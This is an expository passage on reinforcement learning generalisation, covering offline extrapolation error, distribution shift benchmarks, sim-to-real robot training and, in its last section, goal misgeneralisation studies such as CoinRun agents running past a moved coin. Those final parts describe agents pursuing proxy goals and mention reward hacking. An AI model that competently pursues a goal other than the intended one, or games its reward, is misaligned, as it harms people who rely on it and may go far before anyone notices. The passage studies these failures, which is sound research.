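How much does this matter for a full-sized learner? Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, tested it on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forwards. They used DDPG, a relative of Q-learning for continuous actions, in which a second network learns to choose the actions that the value network rates highly. In each of three experiments, a DDPG learner trained only on records that another DDPG learner had collected:

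| Experiment | Source of the records |
|---|---|
| Final buffer | All 1 million steps of another learner's training, with a lot of random noise added to its actions |
| Concurrent | The growing records of a learner that trained at the same time, over 1 million steps |
| Imitation | 1 million steps from a fully trained expert |

In every experiment, the offline learner performed much worse than the learner that collected the data. The concurrent experiment is the most informative because both learners used the same algorithm and trained on the same records. They differed only in their starting weights and in which of them chose the actions. The offline learner did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the other learner's stayed stable.

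Good data didn't prevent the failure either. In the imitation experiment, the learner had a million examples of expert behaviour, but it soon began to prefer actions that the expert never took. Its value estimates diverged and it failed to learn the task. The final buffer contained a much wider range of states and actions, but the value estimates were still highly unstable.

Fujimoto and colleagues call the cause *extrapolation error*: the learner gives unrealistic values to state–action pairs that are missing from its data and uses those values in its targets. They show in a small example that this error also affects the kernel method, which converges according to proofs by Gordon and by Ormoneit and Sen. The example has two states and two actions, and the only reward is 1 for taking action 1 in the first state. The data consist of the best possible behaviour, which is to take action 1 in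 the first state and then return to it by taking action 0 in the second.

Since there is only one record of each action, that record gets all the weight in every state. With γ at 0.9, the method converges to a value of 5.26 for action 1 and 4.74 for action 0 in both states. These values are exactly right for the two recorded pairs, but they also lead the learner to choose action 1 in the second state, where it earns nothing.

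A learner that can act would soon discover this mistake, because it would try the overestimated action, record a disappointing return and lower the estimate. The car controller would steer at 120 once, perhaps crash, and then have a record at the speed where its line was wrong. Overestimates can even be useful here, because they lead the learner to try what it knows little about, as the starting values of +5 did in the ten-lever problems. The DDPG learner that collected the data in the concurrent experiment benefited from such corrections, but its offline partner had only the data from that learner's choices.

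This correction is less reliable for underestimates, because the learner may never try an action whose value it underestimates. It may also require the car to crash before the learner lowers its estimate for steering. People often use offline learning because such trials are too dangerous or expensive.

### Staying close to the records

If the learner can't test its guesses, it can at least avoid relying on them. One approach restricts the policy to actions like those in the data. Fujimoto and colleagues' method, *batch-constrained deep Q-learning* (BCQ), first trains a *generative model* G to produce actions that resemble the recorded ones in a given state. To choose an action, it draws *n* candidates from this model, lets another network adjust each by a small amount ξ, and takes the candidate with the highest value:

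$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a_i + \xi_i}\; Q(s,\, a_i + \xi_i), \qquad a_i \sim G(s), \quad |\xi_i| \le \Phi, \quad i = 1, \dots, n.$$

It restricts its choice of actions in the same way when it computes targets. On the motorway, the model would propose only braking, so the target for joining would be 0.9 × (−5) = −4.5, and the car would turn back.

The settings *n* and Φ determine how far BCQ can depart from imitation. It copies the data when it has one candidate and no adjustment, and becomes ordinary Q-learning when candidates and adjustments are unlimited. BCQ was the only method in the comparison that matched or beat the policy that collected the data on every task. It also did much better than a demonstrator that was made to choose 30% of its actions at random and add noise to the rest. Allowing larger adjustments on expert data made the value estimates less stable and the performance worse.

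The restriction rules out any good action that nobody took. If steering at 120 actually returned 10, joining the motorway would be worth 9, more than turning back, but the controller could never learn this. A later comparison, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), reported less encouraging results on the gain over imitation. With records from a single policy, the offline methods it tested failed to outperform that policy.

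Another approach computes targets from recorded actions only. Fujimoto and colleagues first define it for a table, where B is the set of records:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\Bigl(r + \gamma \max_{a' :\, (s',a') \in B} Q(s',a')\Bigr).$$

The only change from Q-learning is that the maximum includes only actions recorded in the next state. If the environment has no randomness and the records consist of complete trips, this method finds the best policy that uses only recorded actions. From any recorded state, that policy does at least as well as the one that collected the data. It can still combine parts of different trips that pass through the same state.

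In a continuous world, however, two trips rarely pass through the same state. If every state occurs only once in the data, the maximum is taken over a single action, so the rule uses the action that was taken next. Gulcehre and colleagues adopt that simpler rule deliberately. Their learner estimates the values of the policy that collected the data, and chooses the action with the highest value only when it starts to act. This avoids untried actions in training, but allows only a single step of improvement over the old policy.

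The difference can matter even on a six-by-six grid. In *Learning Value Functions from Undirected State-Only Experience*, Chang, Gupta and Gupta (2022) recorded 20,000 episodes of a poor policy on such a grid. Q-learning recovered the optimal values from these episodes. A method that only evaluated the recorded policy learned that policy's values, and moving to the neighbouring square with the highest value still led to poor routes.

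The single step of improvement also needs a comparison between tried and untried actions, and there the network's guesses become dangerous again. Gulcehre and colleagues therefore add a method of a different kind, which lowers the values of untried actions. Researchers often call this *pessimism*. For a recorded action *a* in state *s*, training adds the penalty

$$C = \sum_{b \ne a} \max\bigl(Q(s,b) - Q(s,a) + \nu,\; 0\bigr)^2,$$

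where *b* runs over the other actions and ν is a safety margin. With a margin of 1, the car's estimates of 17 for steering and −5 for braking give a penalty of (17 + 5 + 1)² = 529. The penalty disappears only when steering is at least 1 below braking, so training pushes the two estimates apart until braking looks better.

The penalty applies whether or not steering is actually worse. It also favours whatever action is common in the data, even if the data come from a bad policy. To reduce this problem, Gulcehre and colleagues give the penalty more weight in episodes with high returns. They report that the complete method reduced overestimation by orders of magnitude and outperformed other offline methods on an Atari dataset. Such results show that caution helps when the data contain good actions to choose from.

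Caution is less useful when the records have a gap. In the AntMaze test, which had such a gap, the two more cautious methods lost far more of their scores than DOGE did.

### How many records would be enough?

It is natural to hope that good features and varied data would make such caution unnecessary. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, proved that they are not enough in general. Their theorem makes two generous assumptions:

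1. For every policy, the true Q is exactly a weighted sum of *d* known features. The learner only has to find the weights.
2. The records cover the features as evenly as possible, so no direction in the space of features is short of data.

In supervised learning, these assumptions would guarantee success with a manageable number of examples, and the fitted formula would be accurate even on test cases from a different distribution. But for a task that lasts *H* steps, Wang and colleagues show that any offline algorithm needs at least on the order of

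$$\left(\frac{d}{2}\right)^{H}$$

records in the worst case to estimate a policy's value to within a fixed error with a probability of 0.9. With 20 features and 10 steps, this is 10 billion, and each further step multiplies it by 10. The environment in the proof isn't large. It has only two actions, and its number of states grows in proportion to *d* × *H*.

A simplified example shows how errors grow. Suppose there are 100 features, and each recorded situation has one feature equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. Together, the records cover every feature. But the policy under evaluation leads to a situation absent from the data, in which every feature is 0.1. The value of that situation is a tenth of the sum of the 100 weights.

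Suppose the estimate for the mixed situation at the last step is too high by 0.001. If all the recorded situations one step earlier lead to it, their targets are also too high by 0.001, and so are all 100 weights. The estimate for the mixed situation at that earlier step is then too high by 0.1 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.01. The error grows to 0.1 one step further back, and to 1 the step before that. Reducing random error by a factor of ten takes about 100 times as many records, so each additional step multiplies the number of records needed by about 100.

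Here the data cover every feature but not the situation that matters. The error would stay small in supervised learning, where the learner takes the weighted sum only once, but bootstrapping repeats the sum at every step.

The theorem is about the worst case and doesn't imply that offline learning fails on ordinary tasks. Wang and colleagues note that the problem can be avoided if the data come from a policy close to the one being evaluated, or if the features satisfy stronger conditions, such as being able to represent the result of every Bellman update as well as the final values. The remedies that keep a policy close to the data rely on the first condition.

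Experiments suggest that the amplification also occurs outside artificial examples. *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation* (2021) tested features from neural networks already trained on the same task, which should be about as good as features get in practice. Errors still grew substantially, and offline learning was stable only when the records came from a policy very similar to the one being evaluated.

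Letting the learner try actions itself doesn't always remove the difficulty. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (2021) shows that online learners can also need exponentially many samples when all they know is that the optimal Q is a weighted sum of given features. A learner that can steer at 120 will find out what that is worth, but it may have far more such cases to test than it has time for.

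## Policies in new states and changed environments

Many reinforcement learners train a policy directly, by making actions that turned out well more probable. They then draw actions from those probabilities instead of comparing the actions' values. The policy also gives probabilities for actions in states the learner has never visited, and these depend on how training in other states changed its weights.

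### How a policy generalises

The standard method is the *policy gradient*. The learner tries action *a* in state *s* and estimates the action's *advantage*, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. It then changes the weights θ in the direction that raises the log-probability of the action, in proportion to the advantage:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, A(s,a)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

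If the advantage is negative, the action becomes less probable. Many methods use a value function to estimate advantages during training, but the finished policy can run without one.

Suppose the car controller starts with a policy that brakes or steers with equal probability. At a speed of 20, where braking returned 10 and steering 2, the average return is 6, so braking has an advantage of 4. At 40, where braking returned 4 and steering 5, steering has an advantage of only 0.5. The policy uses the same 8 tilings as before. The weights of the tiles that contain a given speed add up to a preference *h* for braking, and the probability of braking is 1/(1 + e<sup>−h</sup>).

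The controller now brakes once at 20. With α at 0.1, each of the 8 weights there rises by 0.1 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.2, where 0.5 is the slope of the log-probability when both actions are equally likely. That single update changes the policy at other speeds too:

| Speed | Tiles shared with 20 | Preference for braking | Probability of braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 1.6 | 83% |
| 30 | 6 | 1.2 | 77% |
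| 40 | 4 | 0.8 | 69% |
| 120 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The controller has become more likely to brake at 30, although it has no estimate of the return from braking there. It has also become more likely to brake at 40, where steering is better. Experience at 40 will correct this, but slowly at first, because the advantage there is much smaller.

For small steps, the change in the log-probability of any action *b* in any other state s̄ is

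$$\Delta \log \pi(b \mid \bar s) \;\approx\; \alpha\, A(s,a)\; \nabla \log \pi(b \mid \bar s)\cdot \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

This rule has the same form as the one for value networks, but it uses an advantage instead of the error and gradients of log-probabilities instead of gradients of values. The argument's second premise, that similar records determine the learner's response to an untried case, therefore also applies to policies, with the same qualifications.

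A policy's probabilities don't measure how much evidence it has. Suppose the preference for braking is a linear function of speed instead of a sum of tiles, and training has brought it to 1 at a speed of 20 and −1 at 40. The controller then steers with a probability of 73% at 40. At 120, where it has no experience, the preference is −9, so it steers with a probability of 99.99%.

*Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), the method in most of the experiments below, limits how far each round of training moves the policy. Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give an objective that amounts to

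$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\min\bigl(\rho\,A(s,a),\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\delta,\,1+\delta)\,A(s,a)\bigr)\Bigr], \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}.$$

With δ at 0.2, making an action with a positive advantage more likely stops increasing the objective once the action is 1.2 times as likely as before. But the objective averages only over states in the sampled episodes, so it doesn't directly limit how far the policy moves in other states.

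### Small errors that compound

Suppose a policy has learned to imitate a skilled driver and chooses wrongly in 1% of the situations that the driver's records cover. If mistakes had no lasting effect, it would make one wrong choice on an average trip of 100 steps. But a mistake can take the car somewhere the driver never went, such as very close to the kerb, and the records don't show how to get back from there. In the worst case, every choice after the first mistake is also wrong. With an error rate of ε and a trip of *T* steps, the expected number of wrong choices is then

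$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[\,1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\,\bigr] \;\approx\; \tfrac12\,\varepsilon\,T^2,$$

where the approximation holds as long as ε*T* is small. A trip of 10 steps has about 0.5 wrong choices on average, and a trip of 100 steps has about 37. The trip is 10 times as long but has about 70 times as many mistakes. The researchers Ross and Bagnell are known for analysing this *compounding error* in imitation learning.

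Errors stop compounding if the policy can recover from them. If it always returns to familiar states after 3 wrong choices, the 100-step trip has about 3 wrong choices in total, and that total grows only in proportion to the length of the trip. To learn to recover, the policy needs training data from the states its own mistakes lead to. Skilled demonstrators rarely provide this data because they rarely make those mistakes.

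The learner can get this experience by doing the driving while the demonstrator says what to do in the states it reaches. Reinforcement learning can provide it without a demonstrator. Policy gradient methods train on episodes that the current policy has just generated, so the data include its mistakes, its attempts to recover from them, and the resulting rewards. As the policy improves, it makes fewer mistakes and practises recovery less, which may partly explain why random opening moves helped the program that played Amidar.

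Practice in a training environment covers only what can happen there. If a car is trained on roads with low kerbs and later used on roads with higher ones, its practice near the low kerbs may not be relevant.

### Robots that practised in simulation

*Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested on a real robot arm whether practice improves a vision-language-action (VLA) model. Such a model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot movements. Engineers usually adapt it to a new task by training it to imitate demonstrations, but its errors can then compound. Trial and error on a real robot is slow and sometimes dangerous, so the model practiced in a simulator.

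They compared three ways of training two existing models, OpenVLA and π<sub>0.5</sub>, on four tabletop tasks: picking up an object and placing it, pushing a cube, opening a drawer and closing one. The simplest was imitation of 20 to 50 real demonstrations per task. Another added 1,000 simulated demonstrations per task. Their own method began with the same mixture and continued with reinforcement learning in the simulator, while an extra term in the loss kept the policy close to the real demonstrations. The table shows average success rates on the real robot:

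| Model | Real demonstrations | Real and simulated demonstrations | With simulated practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 9.1% | 40.0% | 64.0% |
| π<sub>0.5</sub> | 26.7% | 45.9% | 66.1% |

The largest gain for π<sub>0.5</sub> over the same mixture of demonstrations was in opening the drawer, which rose from 10% to 65%.

Shi and colleagues tested π<sub>0.5</sub> on kinds of objects it had not handled in training and, separately, with the arm starting in poses outside the training range. Success rates fell sharply for the version trained only to imitate real demonstrations. They fell least for the version trained with reinforcement learning, which also had the highest success rate in both tests. Practice in recovering from mistakes ought to help with unusual starting poses, since these resemble the aftermath of a mistake, but it doesn't obviously explain the results with unfamiliar objects.

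The policy had to be competent in the simulator before practice began. When it started from real demonstrations alone, it had made almost no progress after more than three million steps. Practice also required the real demonstrations. On the picking and placing task, a policy trained only in simulation succeeded in 6.3% of real trials, compared with 81.3% for one trained with the complete method.

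Each success rate describes a single trained policy that the researchers tested in two sessions, with only 10 trials per session for each drawer task. The two sessions show how much the results vary between days of testing, but not how much they would vary if the researchers retrained the policy.

### Five things that can change

A policy can practise its way out of trouble that it causes itself, but sometimes the environment changes. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, classify such changes by splitting one step of interaction into its parts:

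$$p(s,o,a,s',r) = p(s)\;p(o \mid s)\;p(a \mid s,o)\;p(s' \mid s,a)\;p(r \mid s,a,s').$$

Here *o* is the observation, what the learner perceives of the state. The factor p(s) can change independently only at the start of an episode, because every later state results from the step before it.

| Component | What it determines | A change that could affect the car |
|---|---|---|
| Initial states | Where episodes begin | Trips start on motorways instead of in towns |
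| Observations | What the learner perceives in a given state | The speedometer reads 10% too high |
| Policy implementation | How the hardware and software turn the policy into actions | Engineers round the network's weights to fit a cheaper chip |
| Dynamics | Which state follows an action | Rain doubles the braking distance |
| Reward | The number the learner receives | A new rule penalises changing lanes |

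A change can occur between training and use, or while the learner is still learning. Wibowo and colleagues use the term "distributional shift" only when at least one of these five mechanisms changes. Their definition excludes the drift of an imitating car towards the kerb, because the road, the sensors and the car all work as before. It also excludes the difference between a fixed set of records and the states that an offline learner's policy later visits. Both count as distribution shift in the broader sense, which covers any difference between the situations met in training and those met in use.

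Observations alone don't always reveal a change in the environment. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts on the left with probability 0.7 and has a camera that shows its true side. After a change, it starts on the left with probability 0.3 and the camera mirrors its surroundings, so the image still shows "left" 70% of the time. The difference appears only when the agent moves and sees itself move the wrong way.

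They also sorted published results by component. One set, from the Robust-Gymnasium benchmark, used PPO to control HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot. The researchers added random noise at two levels, with standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.15:

| Where the noise was | When | Return with less noise | Return with more noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | In use | 901 | 616 |
| Actions | In use | 3,790 | 3,072 |
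| Rewards | In training | 6,812 | 6,351 |

The robot's return was 5,751 without noise. Noisy observations reduced it by at least 84%, and noisy actions reduced it by 34% to 47%. Wibowo and colleagues count action noise as a change in dynamics, because it changes only the effect of the policy's chosen action. Disturbances with equal standard deviations aren't necessarily equally severe, so these results don't prove that observation changes are worse in general. The figures for noisy rewards aren't comparable with the others, because those policies learned from noisy rewards and then ran without noise. A finished policy doesn't use rewards to choose actions, so changing the reward after training would change its return but not its behaviour.

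A method that copes with one change may fail under another. In Adroit, a set of simulated robot-hand tasks, the method VRL3 succeeded about 90% of the time in the original scene. It still succeeded 61% of the time after a small change of camera position, but never after a change of colours. Two other methods had similar success rates in training, 86% and 89%. Under the largest colour changes, PIE-G succeeded 60% of the time and SGQN 32%, but under the largest camera changes, PIE-G succeeded 16% of the time and SGQN 51%.

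Knowing which component changed doesn't predict how much performance drops either. In a driving simulator, the method SVEA had a return of about 90 in training and 98 in slightly different weather, but 3.3 on roads with a different layout. Wibowo and colleagues classify both the weather and the layout as changes in the initial state. They estimated the percentages and returns for the training conditions from published learning curves, but differences this large don't depend on the exact figures.

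### A robot with altered physics

Packer and colleagues concentrated on dynamics. They used six simulated control tasks and made three versions of each. In the "deterministic" version, the physical settings never changed. In the "random" version, each episode drew new settings from a range around the usual ones. In the "extreme" version, every setting came from outside that range. For HalfCheetah they varied the power of the joints, the density of the body and the friction of the joints:

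| Setting | Deterministic | Random | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.90 | 0.70 to 1.10 | 0.50 to 0.70, or 1.10 to 1.30 |
| Density | 1,000 | 750 to 1,250 | 500 to 750, or 1,250 to 1,500 |
| Friction | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 | 0.2 to 0.5, or 1.1 to 1.4 |

Packer and colleagues trained each policy for 15,000 episodes and then tested it on 1,000. An episode counted as a success if the robot walked 20 metres. They repeated the procedure five times and condensed the results into three scores. "Default" is the success rate of a policy trained and tested in the deterministic version, and "interpolation" is the success rate of one trained and tested in the random version. "Extrapolation" combines three tests: from deterministic to random, from deterministic to extreme, and from random to extreme.

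| Task, with PPO | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 86.2% |
| HalfCheetah | 96.6% | 95.0% | 38.5% |
| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | 85.5% | 39.7% | 10.4% |
| MountainCar (driving up a hill) | 100.0% | 84.1% | 90.2% |
| Average of all six tasks | 78.2% | 70.6% | 48.4% |

The HalfCheetah scores of 95% and 38.5% come partly from different policies, so they don't measure how much one policy declines when it leaves its training range, and they aren't a clean demonstration that reinforcement learning interpolates well and extrapolates badly. Two of the three tests behind the 38.5% used policies trained with a single fixed set of physics, and one of those two tests stayed within the random range. The 38.5% is also a geometric mean, which the worst result can lower sharply. Success rates of 90%, 60% and 10%, for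 example, have an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of 38%. The five runs also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points.

Packer and colleagues also chose the ranges by hand so that a policy trained in a fixed environment would struggle in the random version and fail in the extreme one. This makes the benchmark useful for comparing methods, but the average drop is weak evidence of how policies would do under changes not chosen for difficulty.

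A setting outside the training range isn't necessarily harder. In MountainCar, PPO did better at extrapolation than at interpolation. Packer and colleagues found that the largest regions of the extreme version gave the car a strong push, which a policy trained on ordinary physics could use to reach the top quickly. A strong push is unfamiliar, but it doesn't change which action is best. But in Hopper, PPO had trouble even within its training range.

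### Sudden traffic

The benchmark in *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also makes it hard to separate unfamiliar conditions from difficult ones. It simulates an online service that runs on 1 to 10 identical copies of a program. Every 15 seconds, the controller can add or remove up to two copies. Each copy costs money, but running too few makes the service slow or causes errors, which counts as a violation.

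All the learners trained on traffic that wandered at random between 30 and 250 requests a minute. Zhang and colleagues then tested them, without further training, on that pattern and five others, and compared them with a simple rule that adds copies when the processors are more than 70% busy. The violations, averaged over five runs, were:

| Traffic | PPO | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 |
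| Periodic | 0 | 0 |
| Steadily rising | 0 | 0 |
| Randomly wandering (used in training) | 12.6 | 10.8 |
| Bursty | 13.7 | 30.0 |
| Flash (a sudden tripling) | 19.1 | 15.0 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that PPO generalised to the three smooth patterns but failed to extrapolate to the bursty and flash ones. This is less convincing because PPO already had 12.6 violations on its training traffic and only slightly more on bursty traffic. The simple rule was never trained, so unfamiliarity cannot explain why its violations nearly tripled on bursty traffic. On flash traffic, the rule's violations were 39% higher than on the wandering pattern, and PPO's were 52% higher. Most of PPO's increase could therefore come from traffic that is harder for any controller.

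The range of settings is a poor guide here as well. Flash traffic jumps from 80 requests a minute to 240 and back, which stays within the training range of 30 to 250. Traffic that rises steadily to 250 also stays within that range, but it caused no violations. The two patterns differ in how fast traffic changes, and the controller's state contains only current readings, such as request rate and delay. It therefore cannot predict from a reading of 80 requests a minute whether the next will be 81 or 240.

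The results do support a limited advantage for learning. On bursty traffic, PPO had 54% fewer violations than the rule and cost 24% more. On flash traffic, all six learning algorithms had more violations than the rule, although Zhang and colleagues claim an advantage there too. They define a violation as a step on which the service is too slow or makes too many errors. The counts need some caution, because each test has 240 steps but the reported average for one algorithm is almost 989 violations.

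### Cars, bicycles and mixed traffic

A situation can also be new because it combines familiar things in a new way. In *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models*, Duan, He and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated car to drive through a roundabout with four other vehicles, which were either all cars or all bicycles in training but a mix of both in testing.

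Two kinds of vehicle in four places can be arranged in 16 ways, and training included only two of them. The agent could not have found the other 14 by exploring more, because the training environment never produced them. Duan and colleagues therefore argue that the remedy has to come from the model instead of from more experience.

They proposed a *diffusion model*, which starts from random noise and removes it in small steps until a plan of future states and actions remains. The model received a separate input identifying each vehicle as a car or a bicycle. It learned without rewards, by imitating successful trips made by PPO policies that each specialised in one kind of traffic. In mixed traffic it averaged 20.0 crashes, compared with 36.0 for PPO and 37.7 for an ordinary network trained by imitation. Enlarging that network to about the size of the diffusion model made almost no difference,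 at 37.3 crashes.

The diffusion model was trained on a narrower range of states than PPO, since its data left out every unsuccessful trip. Its advantage therefore came from how it generalised, not from wider experience. To explain this, Duan and colleagues prove that under certain assumptions a diffusion model gives a nonzero probability to every combination of familiar elements. They concede that a model trained in the usual way may not meet those assumptions.

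They also found that conservative Q-learning, one of the cautious offline methods, assigned similar values in familiar and mixed traffic in the roundabout, which they interpret as a sign of memorising. Errors like this can also affect policy gradient methods during training, because many of them calculate advantages from estimated values.

A second experiment, in the strategy game StarCraft, includes the comparison with familiar conditions. Each program in a team controlled one army unit, which was one of three types. Some programs trained in random teams, which were usually mixed, and others only in teams of a single type. In one version PPO controlled every unit, and in another a diffusion model controlled one of them instead.

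| Training → test | 3 units, all PPO | 3 units, one diffusion | 5 units, all PPO | 5 units, one diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random → random | 58% | 59% | 64% | 66% |
| Random → single type | 52% | 59% | 54% | 56% |
| Single type → single type | 63% | 61% | 58% | 55% |
| Single type → random | 42% | 49% | 26% | 32% |

Teams trained with random unit types won almost as often when every unit was of one type. When PPO was trained on teams of one type and tested on random types, its wins fell by a third with three units and by more than half with five. The diffusion model recovered part of the loss, but with five units it gained only 6 percentage points, with standard errors of 4 to 5 points. Changing the types had a smaller effect in teams of two, which have few possible combinations.

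With three units, giving the diffusion model the type of each unit raised the success rate in the hardest test from 28% to 49%. With five units, it made little difference. As with Charniak's centred map, a useful description of the state can substitute for experience, but someone has to know which description is useful.

The argument's third premise, that no past experience resembles a novel situation in the respects that matter, is harder to apply to mixed traffic. No single record resembles a roundabout with two cars and two bicycles, but some records show how to follow a car and others show how to pass a bicycle. If the best action depends on one vehicle at a time, the learner has all the experience it needs, provided that its similarity measure compares parts of situations. If the best action depends on how the vehicles affect each other, such as when a car swerves around a bicycle, the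 situation may be novel in the premise's sense.

### What varied training repairs

Packer and colleagues compared plain training on varied physics with methods designed to make policies more adaptable. One of these, EPOpt, updates the policy using only the 10% of episodes with the lowest returns, after an initial period of using all of them. With PPO, it raised the extrapolation score from 38.5% to 53.4% on HalfCheetah and from 10.4% to 21.4% on Hopper. But it worsened generalisation on three of the other tasks, and when combined with another standard algorithm, A2C, it usually failed to learn even with fixed physics. Overall, plain PPO and A2C did better than most of the specialised combinations. Packer and colleagues note that results from CoinRun, a benchmark that tests programs on new levels of a video game, supported the same conclusion.

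In videos from one run, HalfCheetah policies trained on fixed physics ran with a level body, while those trained on varied physics leaned forward and could get up after falling on their faces or keep their balance after a violent leap. In the extreme version, they also took shorter, stiffer steps, which made them slower but less likely to fall. The videos suggest that varying the physics made the robot stumble in more ways, which gave it more practice at recovering. The resulting gait could help with a body density that never occurred in training, because a robot that can get up after one kind of fall may also get up after another.

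Training data has to vary in the features that determine which action is best. In the robot-arm experiments, Shi and colleagues tried to improve picking and placing through visual variety alone, by training π<sub>0.5</sub> on the real demonstrations plus 1,000 altered versions of them. It succeeded in 67.2% of trials, no better than the 71.9% with the originals alone. The altered videos showed the same movements against different backgrounds, so they couldn't teach the arm what to do after a poor grasp. Training with strongly varied textures in the simulator, without real demonstrations, gave a success rate of only 10.9%.

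Even the right kind of variation can't give a policy information that its state leaves out. Suppose the car trains on both dry and wet roads but can't tell them apart. At a speed of 40, braking returns 4 on a dry road and 3 on a wet one, while steering returns 5 on a dry road and −6 on a wet one. If a fraction *w* of the training roads are wet, the average returns are

$$Q(40, \text{brake}) = 4 - w, \qquad Q(40, \text{steer}) = 5 - 11w.$$

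Steering earns a higher average reward than braking only if fewer than 10% of the roads are wet. If 5% are wet, the policy learns to steer and gets −6 every time it meets an obstacle in the rain. If 50% are wet, it learns to brake and earns one point less on every dry road than it would by steering. Packer and colleagues describe this tradeoff in general terms: a robust policy may do worse in many versions of an environment to avoid failing in a few. Training included wet and dry roads in both cases, and more trips of the same kind would only reinforce the choice the policy had learned. A sensor that measured grip would let it steer on dry roads and brake on wet ones.

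## When the training rewards fit more than one rule

Suppose the car controller receives the type of road as well as its speed. In training, it meets obstacles at a speed of 20 only in towns, where braking is better, and at 40 only on motorways, where steering is better. It can earn full reward by braking only at low speeds or by braking only in towns. In a motorway traffic jam at a speed of 20, the first rule would make the car brake and the second would make it steer. The controller has many records at that speed and many from motorways, but none that combine the two, and more trips of the same kind would fit both rules equally well.

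According to the argument's third premise, no record is similar to a novel situation in the respects that matter. In the traffic jam, however, the records don't show which respects matter. Measuring the jam's distance from the data may do little to reveal this problem, since the jam differs from familiar situations in only one input.

### A coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced this kind of failure in CoinRun, the video-game benchmark from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward by reaching a coin. The researchers used PPO to train programs on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin at the right end. When they moved the coin to a random place, the programs generally ran past it and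 competently reached the end of the level. In training, going for the coin and going right had always earned the same reward.

A success rate can hide this failure, because a program that ignores the coin will often run into it by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a program trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of levels. One that cycled through three rightward moves got it in 55.50%, and the small difference may come from the trained program avoiding monsters and lava.

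Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that a program trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of each level could find them anywhere.

But in a maze game where a mouse looks for cheese, Langosco and colleagues had to vary the position much more. When the cheese was always in the top right corner, the program learned to go there. They then retrained it with the cheese placed in larger and larger regions around the corner. The program kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer earned full reward.

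The policy and the value function can also learn different rules from the same rewards. PPO trains both, and in CoinRun the value function gave high values to states near the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the policy took the agent through it in all 114 tests, away from the states the value function rated highest.

### Failures of competence and failures of goal

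The program that played Amidar often stood still when a single line of the board had changed, which is a failure of competence. Langosco and colleagues' slides for a talk give another example, in which a change in image contrast makes a program play badly. The CoinRun program still played skilfully but went to the wrong place. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a program in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the reward only in training. It differs from reward hacking, in which a program scores highly on a badly chosen reward, because the CoinRun reward was correct and the program scored poorly on it.

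"Goal" here describes behaviour and doesn't imply that the network contains a representation of one. To make the distinction testable, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a recorded path τ:

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

The "agent" explanation averages over possible goals R, and the "device" explanation averages over fixed rules d for responding to what is ahead. The weights η are the prior probabilities of each goal or rule. If the reward is low and the agent explanation fits better than the device explanation, the policy has misgeneralised its goal.

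They tested this on artificial paths in a 20 by 20 grid. The method assigned a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed to paths that led efficiently to the old position of a moved goal, and about 7% to paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. It works on a grid, where the evaluator can list every goal, but quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. It also depends on which goals and rules the evaluator includes.

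The distinction matters for safety because a program that competently pursues the wrong goal can do more damage than an incompetent one. A self-driving car that freezes in an unfamiliar town is a hazard, but one that drives well toward the wrong destination may go much further before anyone notices.

### Which rule training picks

Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour rules that are easier to learn than the intended one or that bring success more often. In one of their games, a program needed keys to open chests and earned a reward only for opening them. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the program still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

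It is harder to predict which visual feature a program will follow. Langosco and colleagues trained a program to find a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape tended to matter more than colour in another set of mazes.

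Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find objects with a particular colour and shape. Twelve had one goal throughout, and the others trained on one goal and then another. Each agent then faced 276 different pairs of objects, 100 times per pair. Training did not determine how an agent should choose between two objects, but the choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object, fitted to the choices in some of the pairs, correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

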